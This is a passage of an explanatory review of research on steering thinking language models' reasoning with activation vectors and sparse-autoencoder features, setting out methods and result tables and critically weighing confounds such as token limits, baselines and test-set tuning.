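In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a thinking model called R1, along with smaller "distilled" models that it had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, steered three of the distilled models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, such as verbal logic and probability, and then worked in four steps:

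1. Run the model on each task and have GPT-4o split the reasoning into labelled stretches. The labels are restating the task, deduction, recalling knowledge, testing an example, stating uncertainty, and backtracking, which means changing approach.
2. For each behaviour, average the activations over the stretches with that label, including the token just before each stretch begins. Subtract the average over all the reasoning.
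3. Rescale the vector to the typical size of an activation, and choose the layer where adding it should change the next-token probabilities most.
4. Add or subtract the vector while the model works on 50 new tasks, and compare how much of the text shows the behaviour.

One of the tasks is the riddle about something that has cities but no houses and rivers but no water. When the model wrote "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", GPT-4o labelled the sentence as backtracking. (The answer is a map.)

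Venhoff and colleagues found that adding a vector produced more of the behaviour it represents, and subtracting it produced less, in all three models. They did not measure accuracy, and they capped each response at 1,000 tokens, which is too short for these models to finish many maths problems. Their work shows that steering can change how often a model backtracks or expresses doubt, as other researchers have found with SAE features, but not that doing more or less of either improves its answers.

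### Longer reasoning in ordinary models

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tried to make two instruction-tuned models reason more like thinking models. They averaged each model's activations over long maths solutions, subtracted the average over short ones, and added the difference at the first token of the prompt. For each question, they also added a second vector, the average of the stored activations for the eight most similar questions with short solutions.

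The table compares steering to a step-by-step prompt and to fine-tuning. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Test | Step-by-step prompt | Fine-tuned | Steered | Extra right answers from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 72.8% | 74.8% | 76.2% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AMC 2023 | 47.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 5 |
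| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA Diamond | 30.8% | 35.4% | 36.4% | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 48.2% | 50.2% | 51.6% | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPQA Diamond | 20.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 20 |

All eight scores rose, so the effect is probably real, though most of the gains are small enough to be luck. The largest gain was Llama's 20 extra correct answers on GPQA, where its starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing. Tang and colleagues also report longer solutions under steering, but they show the lengths only in a chart.

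Reasoning length explains only part of the improvement. Adding the long-minus-short vector alone raised Qwen's score on MATH500 by 1.4 points and Llama's by 2.4. Adding the question-dependent vector as well brought the gain to 3.4 points for each model.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, amplified about 150 numbers inside the feed-forward networks, mostly in the last few layers, instead of adding a vector. They chose numbers that were larger on long, reflective, correct solutions than on short, unreflective, wrong ones. These numbers jump when a model writes "wait" and then fade, so the amplification fades in the same way. At their settings for Qwen2.5-7B, the method multiplies each number by about 2.4 right after "wait", 1.4 ten tokens later and 1.07 after a hundred tokens. Whenever a sentence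 contains at least five digits, the method also inserts "wait" at the start of the next one.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the inserted "wait" without the amplification. These are the MATH500 results for two base models:

| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Average length | Answers with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unchanged | 69.2% | 328 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Wait" inserted | 66.0% | 377 | 48% |
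| Qwen2.5-7B | "Wait" and amplification | 72.0% | 369 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Unchanged | 68.0% | 382 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | "Wait" inserted | 64.0% | 424 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | "Wait" and amplification | 76.0% | 441 | 91% |

Inserting "wait" alone made answers longer and less accurate in all six of the study's maths comparisons. The amplification then raised accuracy by 6 and 12 points while barely changing length or the amount of reflection, so longer answers don't explain its effect. On AMC 2023, the full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45.0% to 57.5%, or five more problems out of 40, with answers only 2% longer. The contrast also separated right solutions from wrong ones, so it may have picked out something closer to correctness.

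These answers are also not very long. A distilled R1 model of the same size averages about 3,400 tokens on MATH500.

### Switching on a mode the model already has

Length and accuracy rise together most clearly in an experiment on Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model that answers with or without a thinking stage depending on a few tokens in the prompt. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's activations over its own responses in each mode and subtracted one average from the other. They then ran the model in non-thinking mode and added this vector at every token it wrote. They tested it on 90 AIME problems, with up to 32,768 tokens per response.

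| Condition | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Reflection words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking mode | 18.9% | 2,800 | 2 |
| Strength 0.25 | 20.0% | 3,600 | 4 |
| Strength 0.5 | 28.9% | 6,200 | 12 |
| Strength 0.75 | 46.7% | 9,200 | 33 |
| Strength 1 | 60.0% | 15,800 | 81 |
| Thinking mode, no steering | 74% | 16,000–18,000 | 120–130 |

With steering, the model solved 37 more problems, far more than chance would explain. These problems need long reasoning, which the developers had already trained the model to produce. The steering vector partly restores that behaviour, but the ordinary switch in the prompt restores it better, with reasoning of about the same length.

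The number of reflection words is a poor guide to accuracy here as well. Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode, which raised its accuracy to about 43%. Its responses then contained 12 to 14 reflection words, about as many as under steering at strength 0.5, when accuracy was only 29%.

### Cutting redundant reflection

Thinking models often keep checking an answer they have already found, so several teams steer them toward shorter reasoning. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's reasoning at blank lines and sorts the pieces by keyword. Pieces that begin with "Wait" or contain "verify" count as reflection, those that begin with "Alternatively" count as transitions to another approach, and the rest count as execution. The steering vector is the average activation for execution minus the average for the other two, taken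 at the blank lines. While the model reasons, SEAL adds the vector at each blank line, where the model is about to start a new piece.

SEAL shortened the reasoning of all four models tested and raised their MATH500 scores. The table gives results for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and for sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The last column shows results for a simpler method, which lowers the probability of words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

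| Model | Decoding | Unsteered | SEAL | Average tokens | Word penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Greedy | 67.0% | 78.0% | 4,526 → 3,154 | 76.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Sampling | 79.9% | 81.6% | 4,021 → 2,976 | 80.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Greedy | 85.8% | 89.4% | 3,389 → 2,661 | 87.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Sampling | 89.7% | 91.3% | 3,334 → 2,695 | 90.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Greedy | 90.4% | 91.0% | 2,113 → 1,716 | 89.4% |
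| QwQ-32B | Sampling | 91.1% | 92.5% | 3,650 → 3,160 | 92.1% |

The study's best-known result is an 11-point gain on the smallest model, but switching to sampling without steering raised the same score by 12.9 points. Greedy decoding can trap a small model in a loop. In one example, the 7B model reached the right answer, 12, several times, but kept rechecking it and finished with a wrong one. Steering and sampling both break some of these loops, so SEAL adds only 1.7 points when the model already uses sampling.

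Chen and colleagues also point out that wrong answers contain many more reflections and transitions than right answers to problems of the same difficulty, and argue that the extra steps do harm. But a model that can't solve a problem will keep trying for longer, so some of the extra steps must be a result of failure, not its cause. The shortening was mostly in wrong answers, which fits either explanation. Reducing reflection as far as possible did not give the best scores, and some checking seems to help.

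Code is an exception to the shrinking gains. With sampling, SEAL still added 2.6 points to the smallest model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 400 programming problems, and 6.6 to each of the larger two. Unsteered responses were longest on this test, at 5,600 to 7,600 tokens, so excessive reasoning may have lowered accuracy more there. The word penalty added 5.3 points for QwQ-32B, most of SEAL's gain, and 4.1 for the 7B model, but it lowered the smallest model's score.

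### Building the vector from stable points

SEAL's keywords are a crude guide to what the model is doing. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) collected 541 points where the keywords indicated that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had started to reflect or change approach. They restarted the model ten times from just before each point. The behaviour never returned at 292 of the points, and it returned at least eight times out of ten at only 36.

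The team explains why this matters with a simple model of the activation h at such a point:

h = zδ + μ + ε

Here δ is the direction representing reflection, z is 1 if the model is really committed to reflecting and 0 if not, μ depends on the question and the stage of the solution, and ε is noise. Let p be the probability that z is 1. Averaged over many points, and assuming that μ cancels out when the average for execution is subtracted, the steering vector equals δ times the average of p. That average is 0.167 over all 541 points, so the vector has only a sixth of the possible signal to set against the noise. Over the 36 stable points the average is about 0.9, which gives 5.4 times as much signal.

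Zhuang and colleagues therefore kept only the 36 stable points. To remove what remained of μ, they ran the model on the question texts alone, found the four directions along which those activations varied most, and deleted these directions from the vector. With at most 1,024 tokens per answer, the results on MATH500 were:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 18.2% |
| SEAL | 42.6% |
| SEAL with question content removed | 44.2% |
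| Stable points only | 49.6% |
| Stable points with question content removed | 50.4% |

Vectors from 36 points chosen at random averaged 42.5%, the same as SEAL, so the difference came from which points were chosen, not how many. Once the points were stable, removing question content added four right answers out of 500, too few to count as evidence. The team chose the cut-off of eight out of ten using these same questions, so the seven-point gain from filtering is probably somewhat inflated.

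They then raised the limit to 4,096 tokens and applied the vector, without recomputing it, to two other 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same architecture.

| Model | Unsteered | SEAL | Stable-point vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

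The improvement over SEAL is five or six points in all three models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two models learned from reasoning data similar to the source model's, so the transfer is little evidence of how the method would work in less closely related model families. In the source model, the average answer shrank from 1,547 words to 1,008.

### How the token limit produces gains

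A question counts as wrong if the model reaches its token limit before stating a final answer, even if its reasoning was sound. Steering that shortens the reasoning can therefore raise the score without improving any of the steps. Two teams' tests of a SEAL vector on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B illustrate this, because they used the same 500 questions under different conditions.

| Set-up | Unsteered | SEAL | Gain |
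|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues, 1,024-token limit | 18.2% | 42.6% | +24.4 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, 4,096-token limit | 60.8% | 73.4% | +12.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, greedy decoding | 67.0% | 78.0% | +11.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, sampling | 79.9% | 81.6% | +1.7 |

Chen and colleagues' runs must have had a token limit above 4,096, since the unsteered answers averaged 4,526 tokens with greedy decoding. Steering adds less when the unsteered model has more chance to finish. With sampling, the unsteered model scores 79.9%, above the 78.4% that the improved vector reaches under the 4,096-token limit.

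The reverse experiment fits this explanation. Under the 1,024-token limit, steering towards more reflection cut accuracy from 18.2% to as little as 3.8%. Shortening the reasoning is still useful when the token limit is fixed, but the higher score doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics, and most of the gain disappears when the model can write as much as it needs.

### When the model has room to finish

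Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested larger thinking models (Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and a 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation) and allowed 32,768 tokens per response. The models stated an answer about eight times per response on average, but in roughly 87% of responses every answer was the same.

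The team built a confidence vector. Each time a model stated an answer, they appended a sentence in which it rated its confidence from 0 to 9, then took the difference in mean activations between high and low ratings. Adding the vector from the start shortened responses by 8% to 20%, averaged over five maths and science tests. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, and Olmo's score on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Steering only after the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy (changes ranged from −0.7 to +0.4 points), but shortened responses by only 3% to 10%.

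Steering towards doubt after an intermediate answer made the model write about 2,500 more tokens and state an answer nearly five more times, with little effect on accuracy. The team chose steering strengths that kept accuracy about level, so this result can't rule out a small gain at some other strength. But more checking can do little for accuracy if a model nearly always repeats its first answer.

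In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), steering at low strengths made reasoning longer or shorter and changed accuracy by about 1%. At high strengths, the extra length came from the model repeating itself in loops. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) counts failed responses separately because steering towards wordiness can make more responses fail. Failed responses tend to be long, so including them makes the average length misleading.

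Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasons for about twice as long as it needs to settle on an answer. They used a vector that controls when the model stops, built its effect into the weights, and removed about a quarter of the reasoning on five unseen tests without losing accuracy. They do not claim a better trade-off between length and accuracy than a well-tuned length penalty during training. He and Tang report that their small controller, which decides how often to add their vector, shortened reasoning by 30% to 50% on GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA, with the same or better accuracy. For thinking models with enough room to reason, the benefit of steering is therefore mostly less computation.

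### Asking for it in the prompt

Steering beat a written instruction in the one direct comparison of their accuracy, which tested ways to shorten reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues added "use less reflection" to the prompt for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B under the 4,096-token limit. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.2% and answers became 28% shorter. Steering with SEAL shortened answers slightly more and scored 73.4%. The instruction left 24 reflection words per answer, compared with SEAL's 10. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that reflection is hard to reduce by prompting, but they tried only a few wordings on one small model, and this one still produced about a third of the gain from their best vector.

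The available evidence favours prompting over steering for longer reasoning. Qwen3-8B scores 74% with its thinking mode selected and 60% with the best steering. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compared their methods with a prompt telling the model to reason at greater length or check each step, so their gains may partly reflect a weak prompt.

Editing the model's reasoning is another alternative that needs no access to activations. At points where their models were about to backtrack, Cheng and colleagues either steered the last token of the answer sentence or inserted a sentence confidently stating the answer. The inserted sentence ended the reasoning sooner than steering did in all three models. Steering was better at keeping a model going when it was about to stop. In this experiment, they measured only when the models stopped, not whether the models' answers were correct.

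## Do sparse-autoencoder features for reasoning improve answers?

Most steering vectors come from comparing two sets of texts that researchers choose in advance, such as long and short solutions. The sets differ in several ways, and the vector may mix those differences together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a model's activations into thousands of separate directions, and researchers then look for one associated with reflection or checking. Three studies that steered such "reasoning" features report gains, mostly of one to five points on maths and science tests. But inserting a few words into ordinary text often activates these features, so the gains may have little to do with reasoning.

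### How an SAE learns its features

Researchers train an SAE on activations saved from one layer of a language model. It handles each activation h in three steps:

1. Encode: multiply h by a matrix and add a constant, which gives one number fᵢ for every item i in a large dictionary.
2. Keep few active: set negative numbers to zero, and use a penalty during training to push most of the others to zero too.
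3. Rebuild: multiply each item's direction dᵢ by its number fᵢ, and add up the results and a constant vector to get ĥ, an approximation of h.

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with every active item. Suppose the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and h is (3, 4). The first two directions can rebuild h exactly with the numbers 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third can rebuild it exactly by itself with the number 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours it. Directions that recur in the activations therefore tend to get their own dictionary items.

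The penalty also shrinks the numbers that stay active. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a Top-K SAE, which keeps only the K largest numbers and needs no penalty.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of DeepSeek's distilled thinking models. They used a billion tokens of text, half from chat logs and half from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The SAE has a dictionary of 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers each. About 85 features were active at a time, and the rebuilt activations captured 84.2% of the variation in the originals.

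To steer with feature i, Galichin and colleagues add its direction to the activation:

h' = h + γ f_max dᵢ

Here f_max is the feature's highest value on a sample of text. The experiments use γ = 2, which adds twice that value at every step.

### Ways of choosing a reasoning feature

There are too many features (65,536) to inspect by hand, so each study starts with an automatic filter. Galichin and colleagues looked for features that are active near words suggesting hesitation or second thoughts. They compared R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten such words that R1 used much more often. Their ReasonScore takes a feature's share of total activation near those words (from two tokens before to three after) and subtracts its share everywhere else. It also gives lower scores to features that respond to only one or two of the ten words. They inspected the 200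 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

Other researchers contrast two kinds of text. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared two small Pythia models on GSM8K with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 write out 100 maths solutions twice, once in words and once in symbols. They ranked features by the absolute difference in average activation between the two versions. Features for commas and sentence breaks are about equally active in both, so they rank low. But the features that rank high distinguish prose from notation, which is different from distinguishing good reasoning from bad. One feature the team recommends for steering responds to numeric expressions.

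Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, first filtered features by the words they make more likely. They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns final activations into next-token scores, and kept the feature if at least two of its ten highest-scoring tokens were keywords for a reasoning strategy, such as backtracking or checking an answer by another method. That left 143 features for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 357 for Qwen3-8B. They then steered with each feature on 50 sample responses, and GPT-4o judged whether the target strategy became more evident.

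Fang and colleagues also used ReasonScore to select the same number of features, and tested both sets. In the distilled model, about 61% of their own features produced a strategy, compared with 33% of the ReasonScore features. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52% and 27%. A feature's activity near reasoning words is therefore a poor guide to what it does when amplified, much as probes that detect a concept well can steer badly. SAE features in general also did worse than difference-in-means vectors in the AXBENCH comparison.

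### Amplifying reflection in a thinking model

Galichin and colleagues tested each of their 46 features on MATH500, and nine raised accuracy by at least half a point. They then tested those nine on two more sets of questions, along with feature 3942, which had shortened the reasoning with little loss of accuracy. Their published table covers seven of these ten features. Each score comes from a majority vote over four responses, and K stands for thousands of tokens.

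| Feature | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH500 | Length | GPQA Diamond | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 12.4K | 93.2% | 3.9K | 50.0% | 7.9K |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 11.1K | 93.0% | 3.4K | 46.5% | 6.7K |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 14.7K | 95.4% | 4.1K | 52.0% | 8.5K |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 14.0K | 95.0% | 4.1K | 54.0% | 8.3K |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14.1K | 94.0% | 4.7K | 51.0% | 9.0K |
| 25953 | 60.0% | 12.8K | 94.2% | 4.2K | 53.0% | 8.1K |
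| 46691 | 56.7% | 14.0K | 94.2% | 4.2K | 54.0% | 8.0K |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 12.0K | 95.0% | 3.6K | 53.0% | 7.5K |

Six features raised all three scores, but all six were compared with the same unsteered run. If that run scored low by chance, every feature would look better than it is. Even feature 3942 beat it on AIME, by one problem. The largest AIME gain, 13.4 points, is four problems out of 30, and the largest GPQA gain is about eight questions out of 198. The MATH500 gains are even weaker evidence, because the team used MATH500 to choose both the features and the steering strength.

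The headline result, a 2.2-point gain on MATH500 with 20.5% longer reasoning, combines figures from two different features. Feature 4395 raised the score by 2.2 points with about 5% more text, while feature 16778 lengthened the reasoning by 20.5% and raised the score by 0.8 points. Feature 61104, which had the best result on AIME, shortened the reasoning on all three tests. So in this model, longer reasoning explains at most part of the gains.

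### Steering with and without the SAE

Li and colleagues report similar gains on maths tests. The table gives accuracy before and after steering, with question counts that fit the published percentages. The team also used 100 problems from MathOAI, a set of maths problems, to find its features.

| Model and method | GSM8K sample (300) | MATH500, levels 3–4 (233) | MMLU high-school maths (270) | MathOAI (500) |
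|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SAE | 60.3% → 62.7% | 21.5% → 21.5% | 24.8% → 27.0% | 30.2% → 32.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, SAE | 88.0% → 90.7% | 51.1% → 50.6% | 51.1% → 52.2% | 60.2% → 62.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SAE | 82.7% → 85.7% | 78.1% → 79.8% | 73.0% → 76.3% | 78.6% → 83.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, no SAE | 82.7% → 85.7% | 78.1% → 82.8% | 73.0% → 78.2% | 78.6% → 83.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, no SAE | 70.0% → 74.0% | 65.2% → 69.1% | 65.6% → 66.7% | 74.2% → 77.0% |

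The total across the columns rose most for the thinking model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which got about 46 more answers right out of 1,303 with SAE steering, compared with 26 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 22 for Gemma.

The version without an SAE is based on a derivation. Let x be the average activation over a solution in words and y the average over the same solution in symbols. If an SAE reconstructs both well, x − y is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the difference in that feature's activity. If only a few features matter and their directions are at right angles, the component of x − y along a direction equals that feature's difference. Finding the most distinctive feature then means finding the unit vector u that maximizes the sum of |(x − y)·u| over the 100 problems. Li and colleagues square the terms, which makes u the leading eigenvector of AAᵀ, where the columns of A are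 the 100 differences. They tried the top ten eigenvectors and steered with one.

On R1-Distill-Llama-8B this gave about 56 more correct answers, ten more than the SAE did. Li and colleagues suggest that the SAE's broad training data adds noise to its features. Their results give no reason to train an SAE just to raise scores.

The low unsteered scores are a concern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 60.3% on GSM8K here and 76.3% in Wang and Lei's experiment, and its 24.8% on the four-option MMLU questions is no better than guessing. Li and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.2, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. This setting suits arithmetic poorly because the same numbers have to recur, so some of the gain may come from steering offsetting the penalty. They also used the 300 GSM8K questions to search for good features and settings, so that column overstates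 how well steering would work on new questions.

Answers grew longer under steering, but the comparison used only the quarter of questions with the shortest unsteered answers. If decoding involved any randomness, a second run without steering would also have produced longer answers on average.

### Controlling the choice of strategy

Fang and colleagues tried to control what a model does next in its reasoning. They paused a response, steered the next 512 tokens, and had three language models vote on whether the result showed the target strategy more clearly than an unsteered continuation. SAE features succeeded 76% of the time on AIME problems and 87% on GPQA. The success rates were 62% and 72% for vectors built from labelled stretches of reasoning, using the method of Venhoff and colleagues, and 43% and 51% for written instructions inserted into the reasoning.

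They then took responses with wrong answers, added "wait" to make the model continue, and steered the continuation. A small router chose which strategy to steer towards. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right.

| Model | Test | "Wait" only | Labelled-stretch vector | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
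| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GPQA | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 5% | 8% | 12% |

On average, the SAE features had a correction rate seven points higher than "wait" alone, which Fang and colleagues describe as a 7% gain in accuracy. The gain applies only to questions the model had already got wrong. A model with 90% on MATH500 has 50 wrong answers, so a correction rate 12 points higher fixes six more, or 1.2 points of total accuracy. The experiment also depends on knowing which answers are wrong. Steering every response might spoil some right ones, which the experiment doesn't measure.

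To show that their features do more than promote keywords, the team compared them with directly raising the probability of those keywords, which succeeded only 41% and 49% of the time. In one example, raising "another" made the model write "let me check m=another value" and carry on as before, while the SAE feature made it look for a different approach. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because the main experiments steered the last layer, where no later layer can react to the added vector. Apart from a final rescaling, the vector just shifts the scores of all the words in the vocabulary by fixed amounts. The SAE feature may therefore also work by promoting words, but a whole family of related words instead of a short list. Steering also worked at earlier layers of Qwen3-8B, beyond about layer 20, where the vector could have other effects.

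### Can a few words switch a feature on?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, asked whether such features track reasoning. They require a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning, even when it is reworded, and inactive on other text that uses the same phrases.

Ma and colleagues had theoretical grounds to suspect that an SAE can learn a cue that accompanies reasoning and miss the reasoning itself, even if its dictionary contains all the right directions. Suppose that reasoning text always contains a cue, such as "wait", with strength 1 along one direction, while the rest of what makes it reasoning has the same total strength spread over 100 directions, about 0.1 in each. An SAE penalty with λ = 0.6 subtracts 0.3 from each coordinate and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7, and almost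 everything else becomes zero. They present this as a simplified model that motivates their tests, not as an account of how real SAEs train.

For each model and layer, they compared 1,000 pieces of reasoning with 1,000 pieces of web text, each 64 tokens long, and kept the 100 features whose activation differed most. They then took web text and inserted three of the tokens that most strongly activate a given feature, or a short phrase containing them. They measured the effect as the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation, and counted 0.8 or more as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as small. These are some of the results, in features out of 100:

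| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | Maths | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Maths | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Maths | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

In the main experiments, the inserted words activated 45% to 90% of the features to some degree. That range includes small effects, and the team scored each feature by the best of eight ways of inserting words, which favours finding an effect. Large effects appeared in 23% to 66% of features. In Gemma-3-12B, the inserted words raised average activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 seen on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so a minority of very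 active features accounts for much of the match in averages.

Ma and colleagues then gave 248 of the remaining features to Gemini 3 Pro, which guessed what each one detects and wrote counterexamples. None passed this test. One feature was strongly active on a sentence about packing plates "separately" and cushioning cups "individually". Another was active on first-person plans with words like "effectively" and "thoroughly", even a plan for stocking a break room. It had also been active on a subtraction problem, but not when the problem was restated plainly.

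This test is very hard for a feature to pass, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three texts that wrongly activate it and three rewordings that fail to activate it. A feature for a much simpler concept might fail too, but Ma and colleagues do not report testing one. They acknowledge that a feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning could be spread over many features. Their result counts most strongly against calling a feature a "reasoning feature" just because it is more active on reasoning text.

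Ma and colleagues' work directly concerns the findings of Galichin and colleagues, whose SAE it uses in the R1-Distill-Llama-8B rows. But Ma and colleagues selected features using contrast rather than ReasonScore, so their 100 features may not include the 46 that Galichin and colleagues kept.

### What happened when Ma and colleagues steered

Ma and colleagues amplified the top three features of Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, using the same γ = 2 as Galichin and colleagues. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The 24-point drop is large, although their abstract describes these changes as minimal, and 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. Scores that low suggest that steering stopped the model from producing usable answers.

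This is weak evidence that the features are useless, because the test used only one steering strength. Li and colleagues recommend a strength of at most 0.5, on a scale based on average activation, and stronger steering produced many meaningless answers in their experiments. Weaker steering might have helped Gemma or made no difference.

### How a style marker can still raise scores

Steering a feature that only tracks a writing style can change a model's answers, because what the model writes early affects what it writes next. In the clearest case, *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* steered a single feature at only the first generated token. This greatly improved GSM8K scores over a prompt asking for a direct answer, and in Llama-3.3-70B it matched or beat chain-of-thought prompting with much shorter text. It added little when the prompt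 already asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the feature seems to work like that instruction. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* reports something similar for Gemma-2-9B, where a difference-in-means vector reached 58.68% on GSM8K by consistently making the model write the word "First". Single SAE features did better than that vector on nearly all the tests.

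In thinking models, amplifying a feature for "wait" could raise or lower accuracy. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of the word before the probability of the answer jumps from uses after it. Before the jump, "wait" usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning. Afterward, the model is mostly double-checking a solution it already has. Amplifying a feature tied to the word would encourage both uses, but the model needs new reasoning to find an answer it doesn't yet have.

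Features can also affect the form of an answer. Cheng and colleagues suppressed the three most active features of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B while it was thinking. Its mathematical typesetting and boxed answers got worse in every case, and suppressing one of the features also made the output longer and more repetitive. The most active feature was about as strong on easy problems (75.2) as on hard ones (73.9), as one would expect if it marked the thinking mode rather than a step in solving a problem.

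One finding suggests that the features detect more than particular words. When Galichin and colleagues adapted an SAE to the base model Llama-3.1-8B processing R1's reasoning, only 4% of their 46 features appeared. When they used both the thinking model and the reasoning text, 51% to 60% appeared. A feature that simply detected the word "wait" should have appeared in the base model too, since that model processed the same words. The features may instead reflect how the thinking model prepares to use such words, which would still be compatible with Ma and colleagues' results.

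### Controls that would settle it

Four comparisons would show whether a feature raises scores by improving the reasoning or by changing the style and length of the text:

- **Random features.** *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) has a good design for this. It steers one feature linked to conversational surprise on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and compares it with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones. Galichin and colleagues' table has only an unsteered baseline.
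- **Equal length.** Fang and colleagues' "wait" baseline extends the reasoning without choosing a strategy, and their features beat it. A stricter version would also match the number of tokens. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* adjusts for length statistically, which is less reliable because steering changes the length and hard problems do too.
- **The same words without the feature.** Raising the probability of the feature's favourite words should reproduce the gain if vocabulary is the cause. Fang and colleagues did this for strategy control but not for accuracy. In the reverse test, a researcher would amplify the feature while blocking those words. A gain that survived would be hard to explain as vocabulary.
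- **Fresh questions.** SAE features need the same separation of tuning and test questions as any other steering vector, and several unsteered runs would show how much the baseline varies.

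## Can steering a base model recover the gains of reasoning training?

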